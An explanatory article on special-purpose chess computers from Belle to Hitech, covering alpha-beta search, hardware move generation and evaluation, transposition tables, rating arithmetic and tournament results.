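# Special-purpose chess machines from Belle to Deep Blue, and their builders' forecasts

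## What does a chess machine compute, and which parts can special hardware speed up?

Between the late 1970s and 1997, a few small teams built computers around circuits that could only play chess: Belle at Bell Laboratories; Hitech, ChipTest and Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University; and Deep Blue at IBM. On 11 May 1997, Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5.

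Such circuits are special-purpose hardware, wired to do one task. A general-purpose computer, such as a PC or a Cray supercomputer, can run any program loaded onto it. Both kinds of machine played chess in these years, and both followed a plan that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, outlined in 1949.

### Three jobs and a small tree

Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, lists three components of the plan: a move generator, an evaluation function and search control. The move generator produces the moves available in a position. The evaluation function gives a position a score, usually in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, without looking further ahead. It counts each side's pieces and adjusts the score for features such as pawn structure and control of the centre. Search control decides which position to look at next and carries the scores back to the position on the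 board.

The rule for carrying scores back is minimax. Suppose the machine has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. A ply is one move by one player, so examining every reply to every move is a 2-ply search, which ends in nine positions. The scores below are in pawns, and a plus sign means the machine has the better position.

| Machine's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
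|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +2 | +4 | −1 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +5 | 0 |

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, so each move is worth only the lowest score in its row. The machine then picks the move with the highest value, which is A. A deeper search repeats these two steps, taking the minimum on the opponent's turns and the maximum on the machine's.

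With unlimited computing power, a chess machine could follow every line to the end of the game, and its evaluation function would only have to score the result as a win, a draw or a loss. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) puts the number of possible games at 10<sup>120</sup>, which is too many to search. Shannon proposed stopping at some depth and estimating the outcome from there. A search that considers every legal move down to that depth is called a full-width search.

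Even a full-width search need not score all nine positions in the table. Scoring row A shows that move A guarantees +1. The first reply to B scores −1, so B can't be worth more than −1, and the machine skips the other two replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule that move out, but the second, at 0, does. The machine has scored six positions and still chooses A. This method, called alpha-beta search, always gives the same value as minimax.

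The number of positions the search can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If the machine had tried reply 2 to C first, it would have needed to score only five positions. If it had tried its own moves in the order B, C, A, each would have looked better than the one before, and it would have had to score all nine. Hsu writes that alpha-beta search saves no work over plain minimax when the worst moves come first, but reaches roughly twice the depth when the order is close to best-first. A move generator therefore has to produce legal moves and deliver the promising ones early.

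Row B has another problem if, in reply 1, the opponent's queen has just captured a pawn and the machine can take the queen on its next move. The search stopped one ply too soon, so the score of −1 includes the lost pawn but not the queen. Quiescence search addresses this by continuing past the set depth through captures, and in some programs checks, with each side free at every turn to capture or to leave the position as it is. A queen conventionally counts as nine pawns, so reply 1 is worth +8. If the other eight positions are calm, the lowest score in row B becomes +2, which makes B the best move.

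Hsu and colleagues describe a machine without quiescence search that looks exactly eight plies ahead. It finds a line that wins a knight for a pawn on the eighth ply and plays toward it, although the opponent regains the knight on the ninth. This fault, which they call the horizon effect, could lead a program to throw away pieces for no apparent reason. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. The extra captures multiply the number of positions by only two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand. Since a program typically spends at least half its time in quiescence search, a chess circuit must above all find captures quickly.

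A final way to save work applies only to searches of at least three plies, where different move orders can lead to the same position. White can play the king's pawn and then the knight, or the knight and then the pawn, and if Black makes the same reply in between, the resulting position is the same. Early programs searched it twice. A transposition table, also called a hash table, stores the results for positions already searched so that the machine can look them up. Hsu and colleagues rate avoiding repeated searches as the smaller benefit. The larger one was that the stored results helped alpha-beta search discard more lines.

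### What one more ply costs

A typical chess position offers about 38 moves, so each further ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Hsu and colleagues write that alpha-beta search reduces this factor to about six. Over eight plies, that reduces the number of positions from about 4.3 trillion to about 1.7 million.

The six comes from the shape of the tree. To reject a bad move, the machine needs only one good reply, but to confirm that the reply is good, it must examine every response to it. The levels therefore alternate between one move and all 38, so the average growth per ply is the square root of 38, a little over six. This also explains why alpha-beta search doubles the depth, since eight plies with it take about as much work as four plies without it (38 to the fourth power is about 2.1 million). The gain from alpha-beta increases with the size of the tree. Hsu puts it at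 up to 40 billion times for the 1997 Deep Blue, which searched close to 40 billion positions for each move.

Even at a factor of six per ply, a machine has to be 36 times faster to search two plies deeper in the same time, and one that is a thousand times faster gains a little less than four plies.

If each ply has six times as many positions as the one before, the final ply holds about five-sixths of all positions, and the final four hold well over 99 percent. A designer can therefore build special hardware for the last few plies and leave the top of the tree to ordinary software, however slow. In a 12-ply search, for example, Deep Blue handled the first eight plies in software on IBM processors, and these held less than one percent of the positions.

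### Instructions and clock cycles

An ordinary processor works through a list of instructions. To find a bishop's moves, it reads the bishop's square, steps to the next square on a diagonal, tests whether anything stands there, records a move, and steps again until it meets a piece or the edge of the board. It repeats this for the other three diagonals, then goes on to the next piece. Evaluation also proceeds step by step. The program uses a separate small routine to check each feature, such as whether a pawn has a clear path to promotion or whether the king has shelter, and it runs these routines at an enormous number of positions.

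A circuit can process all 64 squares of the chessboard at once. In the design that Deep Blue inherited from Belle, each square has its own logic cell, and wires connect the cells along the paths on which pieces move. The cells send out attack signals for every piece at the same time, and a network of gates picks the most valuable enemy piece under attack. Hsu points out that this move generator in effect computes all the moves to deliver one. That takes no extra time in a circuit, though it would be absurdly wasteful in software.

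Special hardware speeds up evaluation in the same way, because many features of a position are independent and separate circuits can compute them at the same time. But these circuits take up chip area. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, report that the evaluation function took up two-thirds of their first single-chip chess machine.

The revised chip of 1997 needed about ten clock cycles per position, at 40 to 50 nanoseconds each, which gives a peak of 2 to 2.5 million positions per second from one chip. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on one position. That estimate is uncertain. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues had assumed 2,000 to 3,000 instructions for the earlier version of the chip, and the features added in the revision are unlikely to explain a more than thirteenfold increase on their own.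 Both figures are also for software that reproduces the chip's whole evaluation. A programmer would leave out many of the features because each one slows the program, and the program would then get through far more positions per second than the figures imply.

Search control benefits least from special hardware. It is a chain of small decisions, each of which depends on the one before. The machine could not drop move B until it had a value for move A. The circuits for search control took up only about 5 percent of the area of the 1995 chip. Designers also want to keep changing search control more than any other part, which is a good reason to leave much of it in software.

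A designer who moves chess into wiring mainly gives up the ability to make quick changes. A programmer who finds a gap in a program's chess knowledge can rewrite the routine and test it the same day. The move generator for ChipTest, a far simpler chip than Deep Blue's, took six months to design and four more to fabricate, according to Hsu and colleagues. Deep Blue's first chip took more than three years. Such long development times lead designers to leave things out. ChipTest's first search circuit ignored castling and repeated positions, two basic parts of the game, and the team had to make up for this in software during the early plies. Moving a program to a newer computer also makes it faster, while a chip's speed is fixed when it is made.

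On the Deep Blue chip, Hsu fixed the features in hardware but let software adjust their weights, the amount each one adds to the score. The team changed weights between games in the 1997 match. Changing weights can't add a feature that the chip lacks, so Hsu also included a connection for an external programmable circuit that could recognise new features. The team did not use this connection in the match.

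### Ratings

Chess players measure strength by rating, a number whose difference between two players predicts their score. If *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Against an opponent rated 200 points higher, *D*/400 is 0.5, 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, and the expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. The weaker player should collect about 24 points from 100 games.

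The formula can also convert a result into a rating. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of six against Kasparov, whose rating was about 2815, and that score corresponds to a rating lead of just under 60 points. Hsu accordingly gives Deep Blue a performance rating of about 2875, but adds that six games are too few to take the number seriously.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so each organisation's ratings apply only to its own pool of players. The US Chess Federation (USCF) and the international federation (FIDE) keep separate scales, and a rating on one can't be used directly on the other. On the USCF scale, an average tournament player is rated around 1500, an expert 2000 and a national master 2200. Each class spans 200 points, with C starting at 1400, B at 1600 and A at 1800.

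### Chess 4.5 on a faster computer

The case for building chess hardware began with Chess 4.5, a program that used no special hardware. David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote it at Northwestern University, and it came from a line of programs that had won the US computer chess championships of 1970 to 1973 and 1975 (Slate and Atkin, 1988, *Chess 4.5*). In 1976 they entered the previous year's version in new tournaments on a more powerful computer, a Control Data Cyber, so any improvement had to come from the machine.

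In *CHESS 4.5*, Frey reports that the program played in the Class B section of a California tournament that July and beat all five of its opponents, who had USCF ratings between 1693 and 1784. One of them called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen." Slate and Atkin, who had maintained that the program was about Class C, were as surprised as anyone.

Five wins out of five don't show how large the gain was, because no finite rating predicts a perfect score. The program's starting strength is also uncertain. Elsewhere Frey reports that the two programmers put it at about 1800 early in 1976, which is at least a full class above C. Later play helps somewhat. In February 1977 Chess 4.5, this time running on a Cyber 176, won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong Class A players. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues judged that the program was of Class A strength on this computer, and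 more than one full class stronger than on its regular machine, which was ten times slower.

Judging by the counts of positions, tenfold may be a little high. Ars Electronica (1980) gives a peak of 600 evaluations per second for the program on the university's own computer, a CDC 6400. A later version, Chess 4.7, averaged 3,600 positions per second on the Cyber 176. That is six times as many, though the comparison is between a peak and an average, and between two versions of the program. If each extra ply takes six times as much work, a computer six to ten times faster searches 1 to 1.3 plies deeper in the same time. A gain of about one class is consistent with the rule of thumb of the time, about 200 rating points per ply.

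Slate and Atkin got this improvement without adding any chess knowledge, by borrowing time on one of the largest computers Control Data made. At Bell Laboratories, Joe Condon and Ken Thompson built their own circuits to gain speed, the only advantage they claim for their machine in *Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988).

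## How did Belle generate and evaluate moves in hardware?

Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, started with a chess program that used no special circuits. The first Unix manual mentioned it in 1971, as Ritchie recalls in *Ken, Unix, and Games* (2001). Condon, a physicist, had moved from metals to the electronics of telephone switching. He designed Belle's hardware and Thompson programmed it, according to Marsh in *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* (2019).

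According to Ritchie, Belle's first circuits did almost nothing except generate moves. In *Interview with Joseph H. Condon*, Condon remembers that this machine played little better than the earlier program had. He also remembers that the chess program broke the rules of Unix by accessing the hardware directly. Programs normally reach a device through the operating system, which protects other users from crashes but adds cycles to every request.

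A fast move generator alone could not have helped much. If a program spends half its time generating moves, a circuit that generates them instantly only doubles its speed. Each extra ply takes six times as much work, so doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 ply to the search depth. Even if move generation took 80 percent of the time, the program would run five times faster and still gain less than one ply. To search deeper, Condon and Thompson had to move the rest of the work into hardware too.

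| Version | Work done in hardware | Positions per second | Estimated depth in three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, early 1970s | None | 200 | 5 plies |
| Machine of 1978 | Move generation, evaluation, transposition table | 5,000 | 7 plies |
| Final machine, about 1980 | The same, plus search control | 160,000 | 9 plies |

The Chessprogramming wiki gives the first and last speeds, and links the last to the machine that Condon and Thompson presented at a conference in 1981. The middle figure is the one usually given for the 1978 machine, and is slightly above the 3,600 that Chess 4.7 averaged on a Cyber 176. It is unclear whether Belle's figures are peaks or averages. The dates are also approximate; the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* dates the first custom machine to 1977 and the specialised circuits for moves and evaluation to no later than 1980.

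The depths in the table are rough estimates that assume quiescence search triples the number of positions. Marsh reports a larger jump, from four plies in the early version to eight at Belle's first championship in 1978. Searching four plies deeper would require about 1,300 times the speed, but even the final machine was only 800 times faster than the software. At 5,000 positions per second, an eight-ply search from a typical middlegame position would have taken 11 to 22 minutes. Eight plies fits the final machine better, unless Marsh's figure comes from simpler positions with fewer moves.

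### Victims and attackers

Belle's way of generating moves built partly on earlier work. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the method to Edward Fredkin and its first use to CHEOPS, a chess processor that John Moussouris, Jack Holloway and Richard Greenblatt developed at MIT. Its *Hardware* page also lists a 1977 Berkeley master's thesis by Ozalp Babaoglu on generating and ordering legal moves in hardware.

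Each square has a circuit with a register that stores the piece on it, a transmitter that sends attack signals, and a receiver that detects them. To generate a move, the machine first finds a victim, the square to move to, and then an attacker, the piece that moves there.

A position from one of Belle's own games shows how this works. In December 1978, at the North American computer championship in Washington, Belle had Black against a program called Blitz 6.5. After White's tenth move the board looked like this, with White's pieces in capitals and *n* standing for a knight:

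```
8  r . b . . k . r
7  p p p p q . p .
6  . . . . . . p .
5  . . b . . . . .
4  . . B n n . . .
3  . . N . . . . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R . B Q . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

It is Black's turn, so every Black piece transmits. A knight's signal goes by direct wires to the squares a knight's jump away. Rooks, bishops and queens signal to the neighbouring squares, and an empty square passes the signal on in the same direction. The signal from the rook on h8 therefore runs down the edge of the board until it reaches the White pawn on h2. The signal from the bishop on c5 towards the pawn on f2 stops at d4, where Black has a knight.

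All 64 receivers work at once. Each one that detects an attack raises a flag for what is on its square, and an arbitration network selects the flag with the highest priority, in the order queen, rook, bishop, knight, pawn, empty square. Here Black attacks no queen, rook or bishop, so the network selects the flag for the White knight on c3 and outputs c3 as the victim.

Now only c3 transmits, acting as a "super piece" that can move in every way a real piece can, with the directions reversed. Its diagonal signal reaches the Black knight on d4, which doesn't respond because knights don't move diagonally. Its knight signal reaches the Black knight on e4 and matches that piece, so the first move the machine generates is knight takes knight.

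Belle makes that move on its internal board, searches the positions that follow and takes the move back. Repeating the same two steps would now produce the same move, so Belle masks e4, which stops the knight there from responding, and looks for another attacker of c3. Finding none, it masks c3, makes all of Black's pieces available again and looks for the next victim.

The White pawns on c2, d2, f2 and h2 are now equally good victims, and a fixed order of squares breaks the tie. Each pawn has one attacker, which gives three knight captures and one capture by the rook on h8. In a quiescence search limited to captures, the machine can stop here, after generating five of about 45 moves.

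In the main search, Belle continues to the empty squares. Four Black pieces can move to d6, and Belle tries them in order of increasing value: the pawn from d7, the knight from e4, the bishop from c5 and the queen from e7. It masks each piece after searching its move. Belle uses this order because it matters for captures. A pawn that takes a queen wins a lot of material even if the opponent recaptures, while a queen that takes a defended pawn usually loses material. Captures that win material are also the moves most likely to refute a mistake, so they should be searched early.

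The generator also produces some illegal moves, such as moving Black's king to f7, where the bishop on c4 attacks it. Belle needs no separate test for these. On White's next turn, the first search for a victim sends the bishop's signal through d5 and e6 to the king. A king cannot legally be captured, so the circuit raises a special flag and Belle takes the move back.

In the game Belle chose the rook capture on h2, giving up a rook for a pawn, and delivered checkmate on move 14. An editor's note in Ritchie's article quotes David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who called this "the most beautiful combination created by a computer program to date." The move generator gave the capture no special priority, placing it among the other pawn captures and behind an ordinary exchange of knights. Placing a good move late in the order slows a full-width search but doesn't prevent it from finding the move.

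The game lasted nine more plies from the position before the rook capture. According to the wiki, the final machine did not count getting out of check as a ply, and two of the nine moves are replies to check. If the 1978 machine followed the same rule, a seven-ply search would have reached the checkmate, which matches the estimate in the table. Alternatively, Belle may have chosen the sacrifice after seeing only that it won material.

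### One bit or two

For each level of the search, Belle stored which squares it had already dealt with, so that it could resume generating moves after returning from deeper positions. Accounts differ on how many bits this masking scheme used per square. In an exchange with Hyatt in *Re: HW based Crafty* (2002), the programmer Keith Evans pointed out that Condon and Thompson describe one stored bit per square at each of 64 levels. Hsu describes two, one for attackers and one for victims, and Evans thought two would be necessary.

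One bit per square is enough to track both attackers and victims, because a piece can't move to a square its own side occupies, so no square can hold both in the same position. The wiki's version of Belle's procedure uses a single 64-bit mask for each level and clears the bits under the moving side's pieces whenever it turns to a new victim. Tiny Tapeout's *Chess*, a recent chip that recreates the generator, also has only one such bit per square. Belle's stack needed 64 masks of 64 bits each, or 512 bytes.

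Hsu objects to the stack, whatever the number of bits, because he considers it a direct translation of a software method. In a program, fetching a stored mask takes less work than recomputing it. In a circuit, the last move tried already gives the priority of the last victim and the last attacker, and a slightly modified decoder can use this to block every square earlier in the order. Hsu reports that this ran about as fast as the stack's decoders and took up less space. The improvement would not have made Belle much faster, and it mattered most to designers who wanted the entire generator on one chip.

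The two-step method lasted much longer than Belle. Hsu used it in all his chess machines up to Deep Blue. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *FPGA, (Field-programmable gate array)* page, Marc Boulé's MBChess uses the same cycles on a reprogrammable chip. Chrilly Donninger's machines Brutus and Hydra also followed Belle's general design.

### A quick score and a slow one

Three of Belle's custom boards held the move generator, and four held the evaluation function. The evaluation had two stages, because many positions don't need an exact score.

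Suppose White already has a way to hold Belle to an advantage of one pawn. If another line reaches a position where Belle is five pawns ahead, White will avoid it, whether the exact score is +4.6 or +5.3. As long as the finer points of the position can never add up to four pawns, the machine can stop after a rough count.

The first stage computed the rough count from running totals. One register held the balance of material and another held the sum of the pieces' location values, which came from hardwired tables. When a knight moved from e4 to c3, the machine subtracted its value on e4 and added its value on c3, without examining the rest of the board. Other registers tracked the kings and recorded whether friendly pawns stood on each wing. The score favoured a sheltered king early in the game and a king near the centre in the endgame, when few pieces remain to attack it.

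If the rough count wasn't decisive, Belle ran the full evaluation, which took eight cycles. The evaluator, like the move generator, had 64 similar circuits, one for each square. They scored pawn structure, how freely pieces could move along open lines, the squares around the king, and outposts, which are advanced squares that enemy pawns can't easily attack.

Hsu traces this two-stage method to Slate and Atkin, who used it in Chess 4.5. It suits a full-width search particularly well, because such a search follows bad moves as well as good ones. Hsu estimates that in a 12-ply search, 60 to 90 percent of the final positions differ by more than a pawn from the expected score. Belle's searches were shallower, so the share may have been different, but a full-width search still reaches many positions where one side has lost so much material that a rough score is enough.

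### A search program in 1,024 instructions

The biggest change in the final machine was in search control. An LSI-11, a small general-purpose computer, coordinated the equipment, but Condon and Thompson built a separate processor to run the alpha-beta search. This processor ran microcode, very basic instructions that operate the circuits directly, and could store 1,024 instructions of 64 bits each.

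The only arithmetic the processor needed was adding and comparing 16-bit values, since alpha-beta search mainly compares scores. It could also send these values between the evaluation boards, the transposition table, the LSI-11 and a stack that held the values for each level of the search.

Search control is only a small part of the computing, but its location determined how much information had to pass between Belle's chess hardware and its host computer. Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, a rival program for Cray supercomputers, notes that the connection between the two was very slow. Belle searched 160,000 positions per second, which left about six microseconds for each. If the host had directed every step, each position would have required several messages over that connection. Because the search ran inside the chess hardware, the host could send one position and a search depth, then wait for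 the result.

Thompson later made the search more efficient without changing the circuits. John Fishburn had published an improvement to alpha-beta search in 1980, and when he joined Bell Labs the next year, Thompson told him that the improvement had made Belle 1.5 times faster. Once the first move has a value, say +1, the machine only tests whether each other move is better than +1, which takes less work than finding an exact score. If a move passes, most programs search it again to get its value. At the top level, Belle skipped this second search unless another move also passed, because if only one move passed, it was already known to be the best.

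The transposition table had its own processor and one megabyte of memory, divided into 131,072 entries of eight bytes. For each position Belle kept a 48-bit key, a number computed from the location of every piece, and updated it with each move. Sixteen bits of the key, plus one bit for the side to move, selected an entry in the table. Four bytes of the entry held the result, and the other four held the remaining 32 bits of the key, so that Belle could check whether the result belonged to the current position or to another that shared the same entry.

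The table was small for such a fast machine. If Belle had stored every position it examined, it would have used up the table's 131,072 entries in less than a second. A three-minute search covers nearly 29 million positions, so most results would have been overwritten long before the search ended. False matches were a much smaller problem. Two unrelated positions that share an entry have about one chance in four billion of agreeing on the other 32 bits, so even a lookup for every position would produce a false match only about once in 150 moves.

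Condon and Thompson built this hardware from standard logic chips, mostly low-power ones that were slightly slower but easier to cool. They wired the boards with a semi-automatic machine they had assembled themselves, which Bell Labs also used for physics equipment. The computer weighed about 60 kilograms and fitted in a rack 71 centimetres high.

In 1982 Thompson flew to Moscow to demonstrate Belle, but US officials confiscated the machine at Kennedy Airport. The wiki reports that they considered the shipment an illegal transfer of advanced technology. In Marsh's account, the item on the banned list was an outdated Hewlett-Packard monitor. Bell Labs paid a $600 fine and got Belle back after more than a month.

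### Titles and a master's rating

Belle won the North American computer chess championship in 1978, 1980, 1981, 1982 and 1986. It also won the 1980 world championship at Linz, where it tied for first place with Chaos, a program that searched only the moves it judged promising, and then beat it in a playoff.

*Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, calls that playoff perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search can more than make up for an apparent lack of knowledge. But it was a single game between two programs that differed in many ways. Belle's many results against people are better evidence. Thompson took the machine to the Westfield Chess Club in New Jersey every week for almost ten years. In mixed tournaments, he passed any prize money to the next player in line.

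In 1983, Belle became the first computer to earn the title of master, with a USCF rating of 2250. Condon and Thompson had already reported master-level performances before then. By the rating formula, a player with that rating should score about 81 percent against experts rated 2000. Thompson also played versions of Belle against each other to measure how much each extra ply of search added to its playing strength.

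Later in 1983 Belle lost its world title in New York. Cray Blitz won, Bebe came second and Belle finished sixth. These championships lasted only a few rounds, so one bad game could drop a program several places. Belle could still beat strong programs, as it did when it won the North American title in 1986.

### How much speed was left?

In the 2002 exchange with Hyatt, Evans argued that Condon and Thompson could have made Belle stronger than Deep Thought, Hsu's computer of the late 1980s, by removing some of Belle's inefficiencies. He believed Belle's evaluation was far more extensive, and he wondered whether its builders had tired of computer chess.

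Belle could have searched faster, as Thompson's gain from Fishburn's method shows. Its fixed move order probably wasted some work too. A software program can first try a move that has just refuted another move in a similar position, but Hyatt agrees that this would be very hard to do with a generator like Belle's, which produces moves in the order set by its wiring.

Evans's larger claim, that Belle had a big advantage in evaluation, is much less plausible, because Hyatt replied that Deep Thought's evaluation came directly from Belle's. Hyatt's memory of Belle is imperfect, as he describes it as a box of reprogrammable chips of a kind that did not yet exist, but he was a competitor at the time and knew both machines.

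The difference in strength is also too large for Fishburn's method alone to explain. Over 25 games, Deep Thought earned a USCF rating above 2650, 400 points higher than Belle's. By the old rule of thumb that each extra ply adds 200 points, Belle would have had to search two plies deeper to match it. That would have required 36 times its speed, or nearly six million positions per second. Fishburn's method, the only improvement whose effect is known, was worth less than a quarter of a ply.

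## How did Hitech divide the work among 64 chips?

Hitech, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University, searched about as many positions per second as Belle but reached a USCF rating about 150 points higher. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, led the project. In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, Berliner (1988) credits Carl Ebeling with building the special-purpose hardware. Ebeling and Andrew Palay published the design of the move generator in 1984, and the complete machine began playing in tournaments the next year. Ebeling described the machine in his doctoral thesis, *All the Right Moves*.

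### A chip for each square

In Belle, the circuit for each square stored only the piece on that square and received everything else it needed as signals from other squares. Ebeling gave each square a whole chip. Beal explains in *Book Reviews* that each chip also held a copy of the parts of the board that mattered to its square.

A piece can reach the square c3, for example, only along a rank, file or diagonal, or by a knight's jump, so it must come from one of 33 squares. The other 30 squares don't affect moves to c3, apart from special cases such as a move that exposes the player's own king. In the position from Belle's 1978 game, a chip for c3 would record the White knight on that square, the Black knight on e4 and the White pawns on b2 and d2. It could compute by itself that the Black knight can capture on c3. The other 63 chips would do the same for their squares at the same time.

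Each chip then assigns a priority to its best move, and the generator selects the move with the highest priority on the whole board. Belle needed two steps to select a move, but Hitech needs only one comparison because the chip for the victim's square has already identified the attacker.

This design required a great deal of duplication. The number of squares that matter to a chip ranges from 23 in a corner to 35 in the centre, and averages 28. If every chip stored these and its own square, the generator held 1,856 squares where Belle held 64. This was practical only with very large scale integration (VLSI), which places many thousands of transistors on one chip. A chess move usually changes only two squares, so each chip could adjust its previous results instead of starting again. Beal reports that Ebeling considered this "distributed state" the key feature of the machine.

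Much of the circuitry put the moves in a good order. Belle's order ignored whether the opponent could recapture, but a chip that stores the pieces of both sides can take this into account. On c3, a White pawn can recapture, so Black only exchanges knights. On h2, White's king can recapture, so Black seems to give up a rook for a pawn. An order based on recaptures would have placed the rook capture, which won the game for Belle, even later in the list. Most such captures are bad, though, and alpha-beta search gains more from trying them late than it loses on the rare brilliant one.

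### Knowledge loaded before each search

Hitech had two parts, according to a 1987 description by Berliner quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *HiTech* page. A general-purpose Sun workstation supervised the search and held the chess knowledge in a program called the oracle. The searcher, about five boards of special hardware, ran a full-width alpha-beta search with a transposition table and scored the positions.

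Before each search, the oracle analysed the position on the board and chose the weights for the evaluation function. Circuits called pattern recognisers then applied these weights throughout the search. Berliner and Ebeling (1986), in *The SUPREM Architecture*, presented this combination as a general method. SUPREM stands for "search using pattern recognition as the evaluation mechanism."

Hitech's programmers could make the oracle as elaborate as they liked because it ran only once per move. In three minutes at 175,000 positions per second, the searcher would score more than 31 million positions. An oracle that took a full second would use about half a percent of that time. Applying the same knowledge at every position, even at a thousandth of a second each, would have limited the machine to at most 1,000 positions per second.

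The circuits had to be simple, so Ebeling cut the evaluation terms down to what affordable hardware could compute in one machine cycle. Beal was struck by how often a feature of the whole board could be restated so that the hardware only had to update a few stored values when a square changed. For example, to detect doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file), a circuit can keep a count of White's pawns on each file. When a white pawn captures from the e-file to the d-file, the circuit subtracts one from the e-file count and adds one to the d-file count. A count of two triggers the penalty.

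The weakness of this method is that the search can reach positions for which the oracle's choices are wrong. Suppose the queens are still on the board and the oracle sets the bonus for a sheltered king at half a pawn. Eight plies into one line, the players have exchanged queens and the king would be better off in the centre, but the circuits still add half a pawn for shelter. The oracle can correct this only after the exchange has happened in the game itself. According to Beal, such errors were rare or small enough to be acceptable.

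### Speed and tournament results

Published figures for Hitech's speed differ. Berliner's 1987 description gives about 175,000 positions per second. Time's *In Chicago Playing Hitech Computer Chess* gave a peak of 160,000 in 1988. The Deep Thought team put the speed at 120,000 in Scientific American, as does a 1995 description on the site of the ICGA, the association that runs the world computer championships. These figures would be consistent if Hitech peaked at 160,000 to 175,000 and sustained 120,000, but only the *Time* figure is clearly a peak. Hitech was close to Belle's speed of 160,000. If each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, Hitech would search only about a sixth of a ply less deeply than Belle even at the lowest figure.

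Hitech won its first tournament in May 1985. By mid-October it had won 19 of its 25 games and lost three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess*. It also won that year's North American computer championship in Denver.

At the 1986 world championship in Cologne, Hitech scored four points out of five and lost the title to Cray Blitz on tiebreak. Marsland (1990) writes in *A Short History of Computer Chess* that Hitech had the better position in its game against Cray Blitz but faltered, which allowed four programs to tie for first place, including Phoenix, which ran on a group of ordinary workstations. Rebel, a little-known microprocessor program, would have won the championship if it had used its advantage in the final round. The result is therefore weak evidence of which program was strongest.

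Berliner gives Hitech's USCF rating as 2233 in October 1985, 2301 that December and 2359 in July 1986. He calls the first of these a record for a computer because he puts Belle's highest rating at 2203. Other accounts put it at 2250, in which case Hitech took the record in December. In July 1988 Hitech won the Pennsylvania state championship with 4.5 points out of five, and Berliner calculated its new rating as 2405. That made it the first computer to reach senior master, which starts at 2400. It also put Hitech among the top 150 players in the country, though Berliner had hoped for the top 50 by the end of 1986.

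He also broke down the 52 games that Hitech had played since August 1987 by type of opponent.

| Opponents | Hitech's points | Opponents' points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and below (under 2200) | 15 | 0 |
| Masters (2200–2399) | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Senior masters (2400–2499) | 3 | 1 |
| US top 50 | 1 | 7 |
| Foreign players | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Hitech's performance rating over the 48 US games was 2440. Under the rating formula, a player of that strength should score one point out of eight against opponents rated near 2780, but most of the US top 50 must have been rated far lower. Eight games are a small sample, but Berliner explained the sharp drop by writing that players above 2500 could still search deeper than Hitech.

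In September 1988 Hitech beat Arnold Denker, a grandmaster and former US champion, by 3.5 points to 0.5. Berliner, in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, calls this the first match in which a machine defeated a grandmaster. Hitech was rated 2407 and Denker 2410, so the rating formula predicted a tie. But Denker was 74 and, as Berliner acknowledges, no longer played as actively as in his best years. He blundered in the second and third games. Beating him was not evidence that Hitech could compete with active grandmasters.

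### What was the knowledge worth?

Berliner believed that a chess machine needs both speed and knowledge. He thought a machine would probably remain weaker than any class of players it couldn't search deeper than. He also expected the best players to keep finding weaknesses in a fast machine until its builders had filled most of the gaps in its knowledge. He blamed poor chess knowledge for Cray Blitz's modest results against people.

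The comparison with Belle supports him. The two machines had nearly the same speed, so Hitech's extra 150 points must have come mostly from other sources. Its rating also rose by more than 170 points between October 1985 and July 1988 with no increase in speed. Added knowledge explains only part of that rise, because the team also fixed bugs and improved the search. Berliner admits that some of the early gains came from opponents who underestimated the machine and threw away winning positions. Later opponents prepared for it, and about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer.

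Ebeling tried to measure how much chess knowledge improved Hitech's play. Beal reports from Ebeling's thesis that, after Hitech first went into service, it gained 150 rating points from knowledge of pawn structure and 200 from other knowledge. The team estimated that Hitech would have had to be about 128 times faster to gain as much from speed. Ebeling concluded that, at least for Hitech, adding knowledge was better than adding speed.

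The factor of 128 depends heavily on how many rating points an extra ply adds. A machine that is 128 times faster searches about 2.7 plies deeper, so the team was in effect counting on about 130 points per ply. At the usual 200 points per ply, a gain of 350 points takes 1.75 plies, or about 23 times the speed. That is still much more than the fivefold gain that Ebeling thought a minor redesign and newer components could provide.

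Some of the 350-point gain may also have come from catching up with Belle. Beal gives Hitech a rating approaching 2400, which implies that it started at about 2050. This is well below Belle, which had similar speed and already scored pawn structure in hardware. The early Hitech apparently lacked knowledge that Belle had, and the first features added to a nearly empty evaluation function are likely to improve play more than later ones.

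Hitech's best games owed a lot to search. In the last game against Denker, it sacrificed a bishop on move 10, which worked because of a quiet queen move on move 13 that Denker had overlooked. Berliner reports that Hitech had found the queen move ten plies earlier, when it chose its eighth move. Its play was more mixed in its decisive win in the Pennsylvania championship, over the international master Ed Formanek. Berliner credits Hitech with understanding that White wanted to blockade one of its pawns, and with preventing the blockade. Later it shuffled its pieces without a clear aim, and he began to worry that it would spoil the position. Formanek then made a mistake that led to an endgame of bishop against knight, which Hitech won by calculating accurately. One key move put a pawn on the same colour square as Hitech's bishop, which chess players normally advise against.

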